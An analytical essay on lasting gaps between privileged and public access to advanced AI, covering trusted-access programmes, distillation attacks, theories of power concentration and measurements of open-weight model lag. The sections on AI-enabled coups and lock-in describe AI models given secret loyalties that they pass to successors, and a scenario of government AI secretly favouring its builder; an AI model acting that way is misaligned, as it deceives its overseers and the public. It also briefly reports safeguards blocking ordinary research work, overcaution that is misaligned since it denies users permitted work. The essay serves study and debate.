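# Lasting Gaps Between Privileged and Public Access to Advanced AI

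## What a capability tier is and what would make one last

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which had some restrictions lifted, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Anthropic kept the split in version 5.2, released in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users can use Fable, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

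Arrangements of this kind sort AI users into *capability tiers*, groups defined by the strongest AI capability their members are allowed and able to use. The *privileged tier* consists of governments, AI companies and the organisations they select, all of which have stronger models than the public. Verified security teams in the US public sector joined this tier on 30 November, when they gained access to Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). Everyone else, including most journalists, researchers and civil-society groups, is in the *public tier* and has only the models on general release.

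The public also has finer divisions. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes a ladder that runs from free users through paying and expert users to people with early previews and, at the top, insiders. A person can climb the lower rungs with a subscription and some practice, but needs somebody else's permission to enter the privileged tier.

### Lag and gap

The *lag* is the time between the privileged tier getting a capability and the public getting the same one. The *gap* is the difference in what the two tiers can do at a given time. If C(t) is the capability of the best privileged model at time t and L is the lag, then the public has C(t − L) at that time, and the gap as a ratio is C(t) / C(t − L). If capability grows by the same percentage every month, this ratio stays constant. If the growth rate rises, the ratio rises too, even though the public is never more than L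 behind. If progress stops, the public catches up after a further time L.

In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo (2026) quantifies the case of rising growth using the AI Futures model, which forecasts how much AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, the best internal model is forecast to make research 2.8 times faster and a model three months older about twice as fast, a ratio of 1.4. By May 2029, the speed-ups are 1,700 and 84, a ratio of about 20, although the lag is still three months. These figures are speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap for people outside the companies, who will put much of their effort into work that AI speeds up less than software.

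### How developers control access

An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that a developer sets during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models, which lets them filter, ration or switch off the service. A developer that publishes a model's weights, making it an *open-weight model*, permanently gives up that control because it cannot recall the copies.

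*Safeguards* stop a released model from answering some requests. Refusal training teaches the model to decline, while filters work from outside it. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch.

A *trusted access* programme gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that others do not get. Companies run such programmes. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that the US government also runs one, a "trusted partner" scheme that lets selected firms use the most advanced models before the public can.

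*Distillation* means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also do it without permission, and so gain some of the stronger model's capability from its answers alone. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fable 5's classifiers also check for distillation attempts.

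### Five sources of unequal access

Nardo wrote about safety researchers and auditors outside the AI companies and set aside the general public as a separate problem. The post lists five sources of unequal access, from most to least severe in Nardo's estimate, and they apply equally well to the public.

Non-release, at the top, means that a company never offers its best model outside the company, or offers it only to chosen partners. Bruce Schneier and David Lie's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes OpenAI doing this with GPT-5.4-Cyber in spring 2026. Nardo gave odds of perhaps one in ten that the models of mid-2026 would be the last generation that anyone could buy. Anthropic has since sold Fable 5.2 to the public, though as an upgrade within the same family.

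With deployment lag, the public still gets the model, but later than privileged users. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to customers whom the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), and to other users afterwards. Nardo expects such delays to lengthen as governments become more involved in release decisions.

The difference between Fable and Mythos comes from safeguards. Nardo, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers, doubted that safeguards would matter much, but complaints soon appeared in replies to the post. One researcher wrote that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for the team's experiments, and another, at the research group Forethought, reported that Fable often blocked ordinary strategy work. Nardo probably ranked safeguards too low as a source of the gap, at least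 for people who study AI itself.

Cost and rate limits can put a released model out of reach. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include it in subscriptions for two weeks and charge extra after that. It also sells a fast mode for version 5.2 that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht argues that the newest capabilities keep getting more expensive because computing power is scarce. But Anthropic's list prices fell in 2026. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much per unit of text as the earlier Mythos Preview, and version 5.2 cost a fifth less than Mythos 5. Long tasks use a lot of text, however, so a lower unit price does not guarantee a lower total cost.

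Elicitation techniques, the last item on the list, are ways a skilled owner can get more out of a model, such as training it further on a particular task (fine-tuning) or giving it tools. They can make a large difference. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 files for keeping notes, its results at the card game *Slay the Spire* improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's did with the same help. Any customer can supply such files, but a company's staff can also retrain the model for their own purposes, while an outsider may have to use it as is. Nardo expects this to do little harm, arguing that skills a model learns for one kind of task tend to carry over to others.

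### General gaps and gaps in one field

From April to June 2026, about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview and the public did not. The gap was general, because the public lacked the model's strengths in programming and research as well as its skill at finding software flaws. The release of Fable 5 narrowed the gap to a few fields. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. This is the company's early data, and nobody without access to both Fable and Mythos can test the comparison.

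The average also doesn't show how much the gap varies by field. An accountant would seldom notice it, but a biologist would have run into it constantly, because at launch Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Access also differs within the privileged tier. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on, while its security partners had the cybersecurity filters lifted. These users don't form a single ranking, so one group can be called "ahead" of another only in a particular field.

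### Conditions for a lasting tier

A tier can last even if no single model stays restricted for long. In Leicht's sketch, a new model goes first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American firms, and then to companies that pass identity and security checks. Within months everyone has it in some form, though many people only through limited products. By the time the public has full use of the model, its successor has started through the same stages. This can go on for decades only if four conditions hold, or if somebody restores them each time one fails.

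A tier lasts only if rivals don't release equivalent models, because restricting a model achieves little once a competitor sells a comparable one to everyone or publishes its weights. Schneier and Lie noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller public models. Leicht puts fast followers such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind the leaders. A follower at a steady distance limits how far public access can lag behind privileged access, but it doesn't end the tier as long as the leaders keep advancing.

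A capability tier lasts only if its secrets don't leak through stolen weights, departing staff or distillation. Restricting access makes distillation harder, because a rival can distil only the answers it can get, so fear of leaks gives developers another reason to keep the tier. A company that sells its best model to anybody gives imitators the answers they need to copy it, and Leicht argues that no developer can keep recovering its research costs in the half-year before a copy appears. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and narrower default access.

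The holders must also keep a reason to withhold access. They usually cite misuse, but that reason can weaken once defenders have repaired the flaws that a model finds. Scarce computing power may be a longer-lasting reason, since every additional customer occupies chips that the company could use elsewhere. Governments may have their own motives. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency with a stock of undisclosed software flaws would like to know which of them a new model can find before the software's makers do. Leicht adds that agencies have exploited such flaws first in the past, but it is conjecture that they would restrict an AI model for this purpose.

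AI companies' need for revenue makes a lasting gap less likely. OpenAI said in June that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default", and one reader asked Nardo how AI companies could keep growing without selling better models. Nardo answered that existing models would keep spreading, and that private demonstrations to investors or government money could cover the rest. Those seem a poor substitute for customers if a company withholds a whole model. But a company that withholds only the ability to break into computers loses few sales, as the 95% figure suggests. A lasting gap is therefore more likely in particular fields than in all of them.

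Finally, a gap will last only if no rule forces release. A legislature could require companies to offer the public whatever their own staff use, or it could pay for wider access. According to Axios, nearly 90% of urban homes in the United States had electricity by 1930, against roughly 10% of farms, and it took a New Deal agency and years of federal loans to close the gap. American policy in 2026 leans towards delaying release. The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, where appropriate to the version with the fewest safeguards, but this does not widen public access.

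In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, Tanabe (2026) argues that the future of restricted AI depends on how soon comparable models spread and how strictly their holders govern access. The paper describes three possible outcomes: controlled access expands, governance fragments into an unstable two-tier system, or restrictions erode until everyone has the capability in practice. Tanabe thought the first was under way in June 2026. Anthropic's larger verification programmes of November fit that reading, but half a year of evidence is little basis for projecting decades ahead.

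### Four effects and the evidence on them

A lasting tier could change how well public institutions oversee the holders of strong AI, whether the public can check their claims, what outside auditors can find, and who has power over whom. The present arrangement began only in April 2026, so evidence on all four effects has to come from other sources.

Legislatures, courts and regulators are responsible for oversight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. Its argument concerns who takes part in the decision today. It would take years to see whether overseers become less able to control better-equipped bodies, and the longest records concern older institutions such as intelligence agencies, whose advantage came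 from secrets and special equipment.

Outsiders already have trouble checking companies' claims about models they can't use. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings for security flaws 89% of the time. Schneier and Lie replied that outsiders didn't know how often the model had raised false alarms, so the published successes might not be typical. Outsiders can test such claims later only if the company releases the model.

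An *outside auditor* is a person or group that tests a model or investigates its developer without working for the developer. Auditors' access varied in mid-2026. According to researchers replying to Nardo, the evaluator METR was able to test GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release, while Apollo Research, which does similar work, did not have access to Fable without its filters on AI research. Researchers cannot learn from such cases what auditors with less access missed, because nobody can count the faults that an auditor had no means of finding. They have to estimate this from trials in which they deliberately vary access.

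The balance of power is the hardest of the four to observe. Leicht expects countries with access to the strongest models to become richer and safer than those without. But wealth and security depend on many things besides AI, so a change in either would be hard to trace to model access, even in hindsight. Experiments can give two groups unequal models and measure which does better, but they are short, and the advantages of a lasting tier would build up over years.

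## Theories of how unequal access to AI shifts power

Writers have argued since at least the 1940s about what happens when only a few people hold a powerful technology. Some expect the holders to rule everyone else. Others think it would be worse if everyone had the technology, and still others doubt that having it first brings much power.

### Expensive weapons and small armies

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell asked how difficult the new weapon was to make. He proposed that, with some exceptions, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap, simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. Almost any country could produce muskets, so rebels could arm themselves, and Orwell thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. Tanks and bombers need heavy industry. By his count, the number of states able to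 wage war on a grand scale fell from five in 1939 to three in 1945.

Orwell expected the atomic bomb, which three or four countries could build, to concentrate power further. Its owners could not conquer one another, so they would probably agree tacitly never to use it against each other and would threaten only people unable to retaliate. He feared this stability more than war, because subject peoples would lose all power to revolt and a few closed-off empires would go on ruling the world.

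In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the *military participation ratio* as the share of a population that the state uses for war. Andreski argued that inequality falls as the ratio rises, because rulers who need most people to fight must offer them something in return. When a small force with expensive equipment is enough, rulers can keep more for themselves. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) gives some support to this argument. It found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not.

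Orwell asked whether people can fight their rulers, and Andreski asked whether rulers need them. With AI the two questions can have different answers, because people could keep all their rifles while rulers no longer need them as soldiers or workers.

Orwell's forecast was partly right. The great powers avoided fighting each other directly, but most colonies became independent within a generation, and lightly armed guerrillas outlasted nuclear powers in Vietnam and Afghanistan. As the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out, he also didn't consider what would happen if one of the super-states collapsed. The Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did nothing to prevent its collapse. A weapon can be decisive between states and still be nearly useless for governing people. AI could be far more useful for governing, since it can watch, sort, advise and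 persuade.

AI also doesn't fit neatly into either of Orwell's classes. A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so as long as nobody else has an equivalent, its owner can choose whether to restrict it to a few users, like a battleship, or make it widely available, like a rifle. Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A cheap model that stays a few months behind the leading ones might fail this condition, since the stronger side could use its newer model to defend itself.

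### Power without other people's cooperation

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to help them. Soldiers can decline to fire, officials can resign and engineers can talk to the press. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They single out three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. A developer could give a model secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. And a small group could have exclusive access to the capabilities most useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons design and hacking. This third danger would be the most extreme form of a capability tier, in which one group has the equivalent of millions of skilled workers and nobody else has anything comparable.

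Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. It illustrates how much cooperation large projects have needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. If AI can do such work, money can buy labour directly, and the people with the best models will get the most labour for their money.

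The profile describes three ways unequal access to AI could become political power, which would probably reinforce one another. One is to seize an existing institution, for example with automated weapons that obey a single official. A company could also hide a loyalty in one model and have that model pass it on to its successors until one of them runs part of an army. Outsiders with weaker models would have trouble finding the hidden loyalty. In the profile's fictional scenario, set in 2029 to 2035, a government council's AI systems secretly favour the company that built them, and the models available to others are not advanced enough to detect this.

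Wealth could have the same effect without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because productive workers pay taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar compared this to the "resource curse" of autocracies that depend on oil revenue.

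The profile calls its remaining route *epistemic interference*, meaning damage to people's ability to understand events and act together. Some of this damage would be deliberate, such as lobbying campaigns tailored to each legislator, but some could happen without any plan. If events move too fast for people to follow without AI advice, they will depend on advisers built by companies that have an interest in the answer and use better models themselves. A capability tier would make this worse, because secrecy about the best models also hides what their holders can do.

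80,000 Hours acknowledges that these scenarios are uncertain. It calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and lists reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may speed up its own development only a little, so that no company gets far ahead. Competition may keep giving customers better models. People trying to seize power may distrust their own AI systems, which could turn on them. Perhaps the most concrete obstacle today is AI companies' need for revenue. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's remark that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve 100 companies of the government's choosing.

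The arguments also come from a small group of people, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the number of publications might suggest. Hadshar wrote or co-wrote two of the main texts, and according to the profile, only a few dozen people work on the problem.

#### Could such an advantage become permanent?

Past dictatorships have ended because leaders died, successors wanted different things, subordinates defected or foreign rivals invaded. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI able to do all human intellectual work could remove each of these causes. Computers can store a detailed statement of a regime's goals indefinitely, using error correction to keep it exact. AI systems can apply those goals to new situations, and the regime can compare the systems with earlier copies to catch any drift. Keeping copies at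 many sites protects them from disasters. If no outside power is strong enough to interfere, such a regime could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines did all the economic and military work. Both arguments assume that the founders know how to make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, and that they already dominate the world or have the agreement of those who do. The lock-in paper makes a strong case that permanence is possible under these very demanding conditions, but gives much less reason to expect that a company a few months ahead would ever meet them. Privileged access that its holders renew with each new model depends on decisions that people can change.

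### When wide access is the greater danger

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret forever, and they could not ban glass, metal and electricity. Enough people would use the method to make cities uninhabitable.

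Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows whether the urn contains one. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

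- States have only a limited ability to stop individuals before they act.
- No authority can reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

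In the easy-nukes case, the risk depends mostly on how many people have access. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a group of 50 would almost certainly include no one who would, while a billion people would include about a thousand. Vetting users can lower that proportion, but no vetting scheme works on everyone.

Orwell considered the same possibility in 1945. He wrote that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have returned the world to barbarism, or might have ended the centralised police state. Bostrom's case rests on the first outcome. His remedies include effective world government and surveillance good enough to stop almost any individual, which would make the second outcome impossible. He recognised that a tyrant could abuse these powers, and he did not claim to have shown that his hypothesis is true.

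Restricting access would not remove all the dangers Bostrom describes, either. He also considers technologies that would tempt powerful states to strike first because the first to strike would win. Giving only those states access would not reduce this danger, because it comes from them. His argument supports a privileged tier only where harm comes mainly from the number of people who have the capability and the public has no good defence.

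Writers disagree about whether any AI model meets those conditions. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in May 2026 that AI's risks, including some that even developers did not foresee, could justify government limits on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They wrote that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and in their view restrictions can gain a few months at most. They would use that time to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the networks of hospitals and schools.

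Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the automated tools that search software for flaws. For years these tools have worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, yet they have mostly benefited defenders. The precedent is a good one for software, whose makers can release a fix within days, but a weaker one for biology. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker with a good biology model would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which authorities can monitor.

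### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their general view a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work, and each of these takes its own time. Electric power stations had been running for nearly 40 years before factories became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

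Early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The most important distinction for capability tiers is between capability, what a system can do, and power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing without limit, but they think institutions can use audits, access controls and industry-specific rules to stop it from turning into power. A ministry with rigid procedures could therefore get less from the newest model than a well-organised company gets from last year's. If so, the lag in access may matter less than differences in how well organisations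 use the models they have.

*AI as Normal Technology* lists the concentration of power among the serious risks of AI. It opposes *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, partly because such policies leave a few companies in charge of models that everybody depends on, and only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. 80,000 Hours expects a very different future but also sees danger in exclusive access. Its profile recommends sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several independent bodies, including legislatures and auditors.

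The argument has two limits. The essay expressly leaves out military AI, where Orwell's and Forethought's concerns are strongest. And in their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. The same must be true of a small team of government hackers, so slow adoption offers the least reassurance in cybersecurity, where privileged access was most developed in 2026.

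Narayanan has since written, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call advanced AI transformative and say that institutions need serious reform, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. A discontinuity of the kind Narayanan describes would begin inside the AI companies, on models that outsiders can't use.

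### Can AI replace the people who might refuse?

The Forethought argument depends most on the claim that a small group with good enough AI can do without everybody else's cooperation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence does not promise "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, large organisations will still include people who can refuse to cooperate.

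The step doesn't require AI to replace everyone, however. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004% with 1,000 people, 37% with 100, and 90% with 10. Real refusals are not independent, because conspirators choose loyal helpers and one refusal can encourage others. Even so, the calculation shows why replacing most of the helpers could matter nearly as much as replacing them all.

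Seizing power takes more than labour, which is a harder problem for the argument. The 80,000 Hours profile cites coups in which a few battalions succeeded by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it, as evidence that a small force can be enough. But these coups also depended on many armed people choosing not to act. An AI workforce could supply the planners and perhaps the soldiers, but the plotters would still have to frighten, persuade or distract everyone able to resist them.

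Hadshar accepts a version of this objection. Almost everybody would lose if power became extremely concentrated, including most people who are powerful now, so they have good reason to unite against it. But she told Qureshi they might fail because AI could advance faster than institutions can respond. People might also not recognise a permanent shift while it was happening, or might be busy with a war or mass unemployment. The gains from AI could make many of today's elites richer, and so less inclined to object. She doesn't expect the United States to abolish elections, but she imagines biased AI systems helping parties choose candidates who suit the technology companies. Voters would pick whoever offered the best handouts, and a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment.

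Only the point about speed requires very rapid AI progress. Buying off opponents is an old method, and elections have lost their meaning in many countries without AI. But these methods usually produce corrupt or authoritarian governments of a familiar kind, which sometimes fall. The argument that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions still depends on AI that can do nearly all valuable work. Hadshar said in the interview that if AI had stopped at its December 2025 level, she would have worried only about moderate concentration of power of the sort seen before.

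People also have to decide to give AI critical jobs, such as controlling an army's weapons or writing a court's judgments, and they make that decision while humans are still in charge. The claim that AI can replace everyone who might refuse is therefore least convincing for those jobs, at least until the people who hold them agree to give them up. It is more convincing inside AI companies, where a few executives can decide how much of the work to automate and outsiders may not hear about it.

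### Domination without abuse

People with privileged access to AI might not misuse their advantage. 80,000 Hours grants that AI could make everybody rich, that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason for repression, and that decent people might end up in charge.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, the slave is unfree because everything depends on the master's continued goodwill. The slave therefore has reason to flatter the master and watch the master's moods. In *On the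 People's Terms* (2012), Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

On this definition, having a better AI model amounts to domination only if it gives the holder power over other people's choices. A laboratory that gets a stronger biology model gains no such power, but an agency that can break into anybody's computer does, even if it never breaks into one. So does a government or company that can withdraw a model that other people depend on. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes this point about the US government's ban on foreign use of Fable and Mythos. The ban showed other countries that Washington could withhold American AI "at will", which is close to what Pettit means by arbitrary.

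Even a benevolent privileged tier would therefore wrong people by holding unchecked power over them. To correct this, the tier would have to be accountable to those people. Published criteria for access, a right of appeal and courts that can overrule a refusal would all help, but only if courts and legislatures could understand what the tier was doing, which might itself require access to strong models.

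Pettit's theory allows a state to restrict an AI capability to protect its citizens, provided that the citizens control how it does so. He worries about domination by the state but also about private domination, which includes the power of a criminal who can break into anyone's computer.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that freedom depends on the likelihood of interference rather than its mere possibility. Any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on somebody, but it seems odd to call that person unfree for that reason. The objection has some force when those with privileged access are very unlikely to interfere with others. But over several decades the leaders of companies and governments change many times, and outsiders have little basis for judging what the next ones will do. If the gap in access lasts that long, the two views may recommend much the same safeguards.

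### What evidence could contradict these theories

After 1945, several states held decisive, expensive technologies for long periods while their citizens kept or gained rights, so Orwell's rule can't be true of every costly weapon. Andreski's narrower version predicts that governments will offer people less as armies and economies need fewer of them. Stable taxes and public services in a country where AI had replaced much of the workforce would count against this prediction. Rising inequality would be weaker evidence for it, since inequality has many other causes.

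If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, large undertakings should need fewer people, and the number should fall fastest in organisations with the best models. Their theory would be weakened if those organisations still needed about as many people in posts where a refusal could stop a project. They also expect secret loyalties in AI systems to be hard to find, so if auditors with weaker models could find them, that would remove one of the routes to a coup they describe. The absence of an AI-enabled coup so far is weak evidence against them, because they expect the danger to come from more capable systems than today's. Researchers can test part of the case for a million-year lock-in by checking whether AI systems keep the same goals through repeated retraining, though nobody can observe the lock-in itself.

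Bostrom's general hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, because the next technology invented could always be the one that devastates civilization. People can test it one technology at a time. If a capability moves from a few vetted users to the public and serious harm does not increase, the case for having restricted that capability weakens. A period without disaster is weaker evidence when the possible disasters are rare and very large.

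*AI as Normal Technology* is the easiest of these theories to test. It implies that early access brings little advantage until organisations change how they work. Evidence that privileged users had quickly turned a lead of a few months into lasting wealth or political control would contradict this. The essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will. Whether the persuasion prediction fails depends partly on what counts as acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

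## Measurements of how far the public lags

The value of a head start depends partly on its length. Outsiders can't directly measure the lag between the privileged and public tiers, because AI companies publish few scores for the models they keep to themselves. But researchers can measure how far open-weight models trail *closed* ones, whose weights stay private.

In most fields, the public lags AI companies only by the time between a model's first internal use and its release, not by the open-weight lag, because anyone can buy Fable 5.2. But in fields that safeguards block, such as hacking, the strongest model the public can use freely is probably an open-weight one. The same would be true in every field if companies stopped selling their best models.

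### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests and counting the time between the two releases. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates a 64-day lag at release, counting from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The index puts models from different years on one scale.

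The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December it was 93 days, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in summer 2026.

The same model's measured lag can vary widely depending on the tests used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. On a broader index from the research group Epoch AI, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. *On Kimi K3* gives a median guess of six months.

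These figures all measure past lags, and the public may wait longer for a model as good as today's best closed one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended the trend lines and projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That date now looks too late, because Fable 5 scored about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November. But Raschka's index may favor open models, so the forecast hasn't clearly failed by the paper's own measure.

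### Epoch AI's series

Epoch AI has published the longest series of estimates. Its Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A statistical model fits all these numbers together to best predict the observed scores, so models can be compared on one scale even if they weren't all run on the same benchmarks.

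In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by three months on average since January 2023. The gap was about 7 index points, similar to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher actual score, the lag rose to six months.

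The newest figure in the series covers only cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April), while the best closed models had reached 171. They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

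The seven-month cyber estimate seems to compare scores directly, so the comparable figure for general capability is the stricter six-month one. The cyber estimate was also measured back from October, several weeks after GLM-5.3 was released, which makes the lag look longer. These numbers are therefore not evidence that the lag grew from three months to seven.

British government tests suggest that the cyber lag has shortened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost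 seven months older. This suggests a longer lag on long tasks, but AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

A trailing model can also cross an important threshold before it matches the leader's overall score. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. GLM-5.3 still scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber scale. For a dangerous capability, how long a trailing model takes to cross the threshold may matter more than how long it takes to match the leader's score.

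### Why private tests show a longer lag

Another analysis from 2026 used 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with mostly private ones. Open models trailed closed models by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts chose a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, the lag was shortest around that time and grew afterwards on both kinds of test.

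The most likely reason for the difference is that when a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can keep adjusting the model until its score improves. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this, and warns that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. The two analyses also use different methods. Epoch AI's 5% rule shortens the measured lag, while the ladder method counts how long each lead lasted before an open model closed it.

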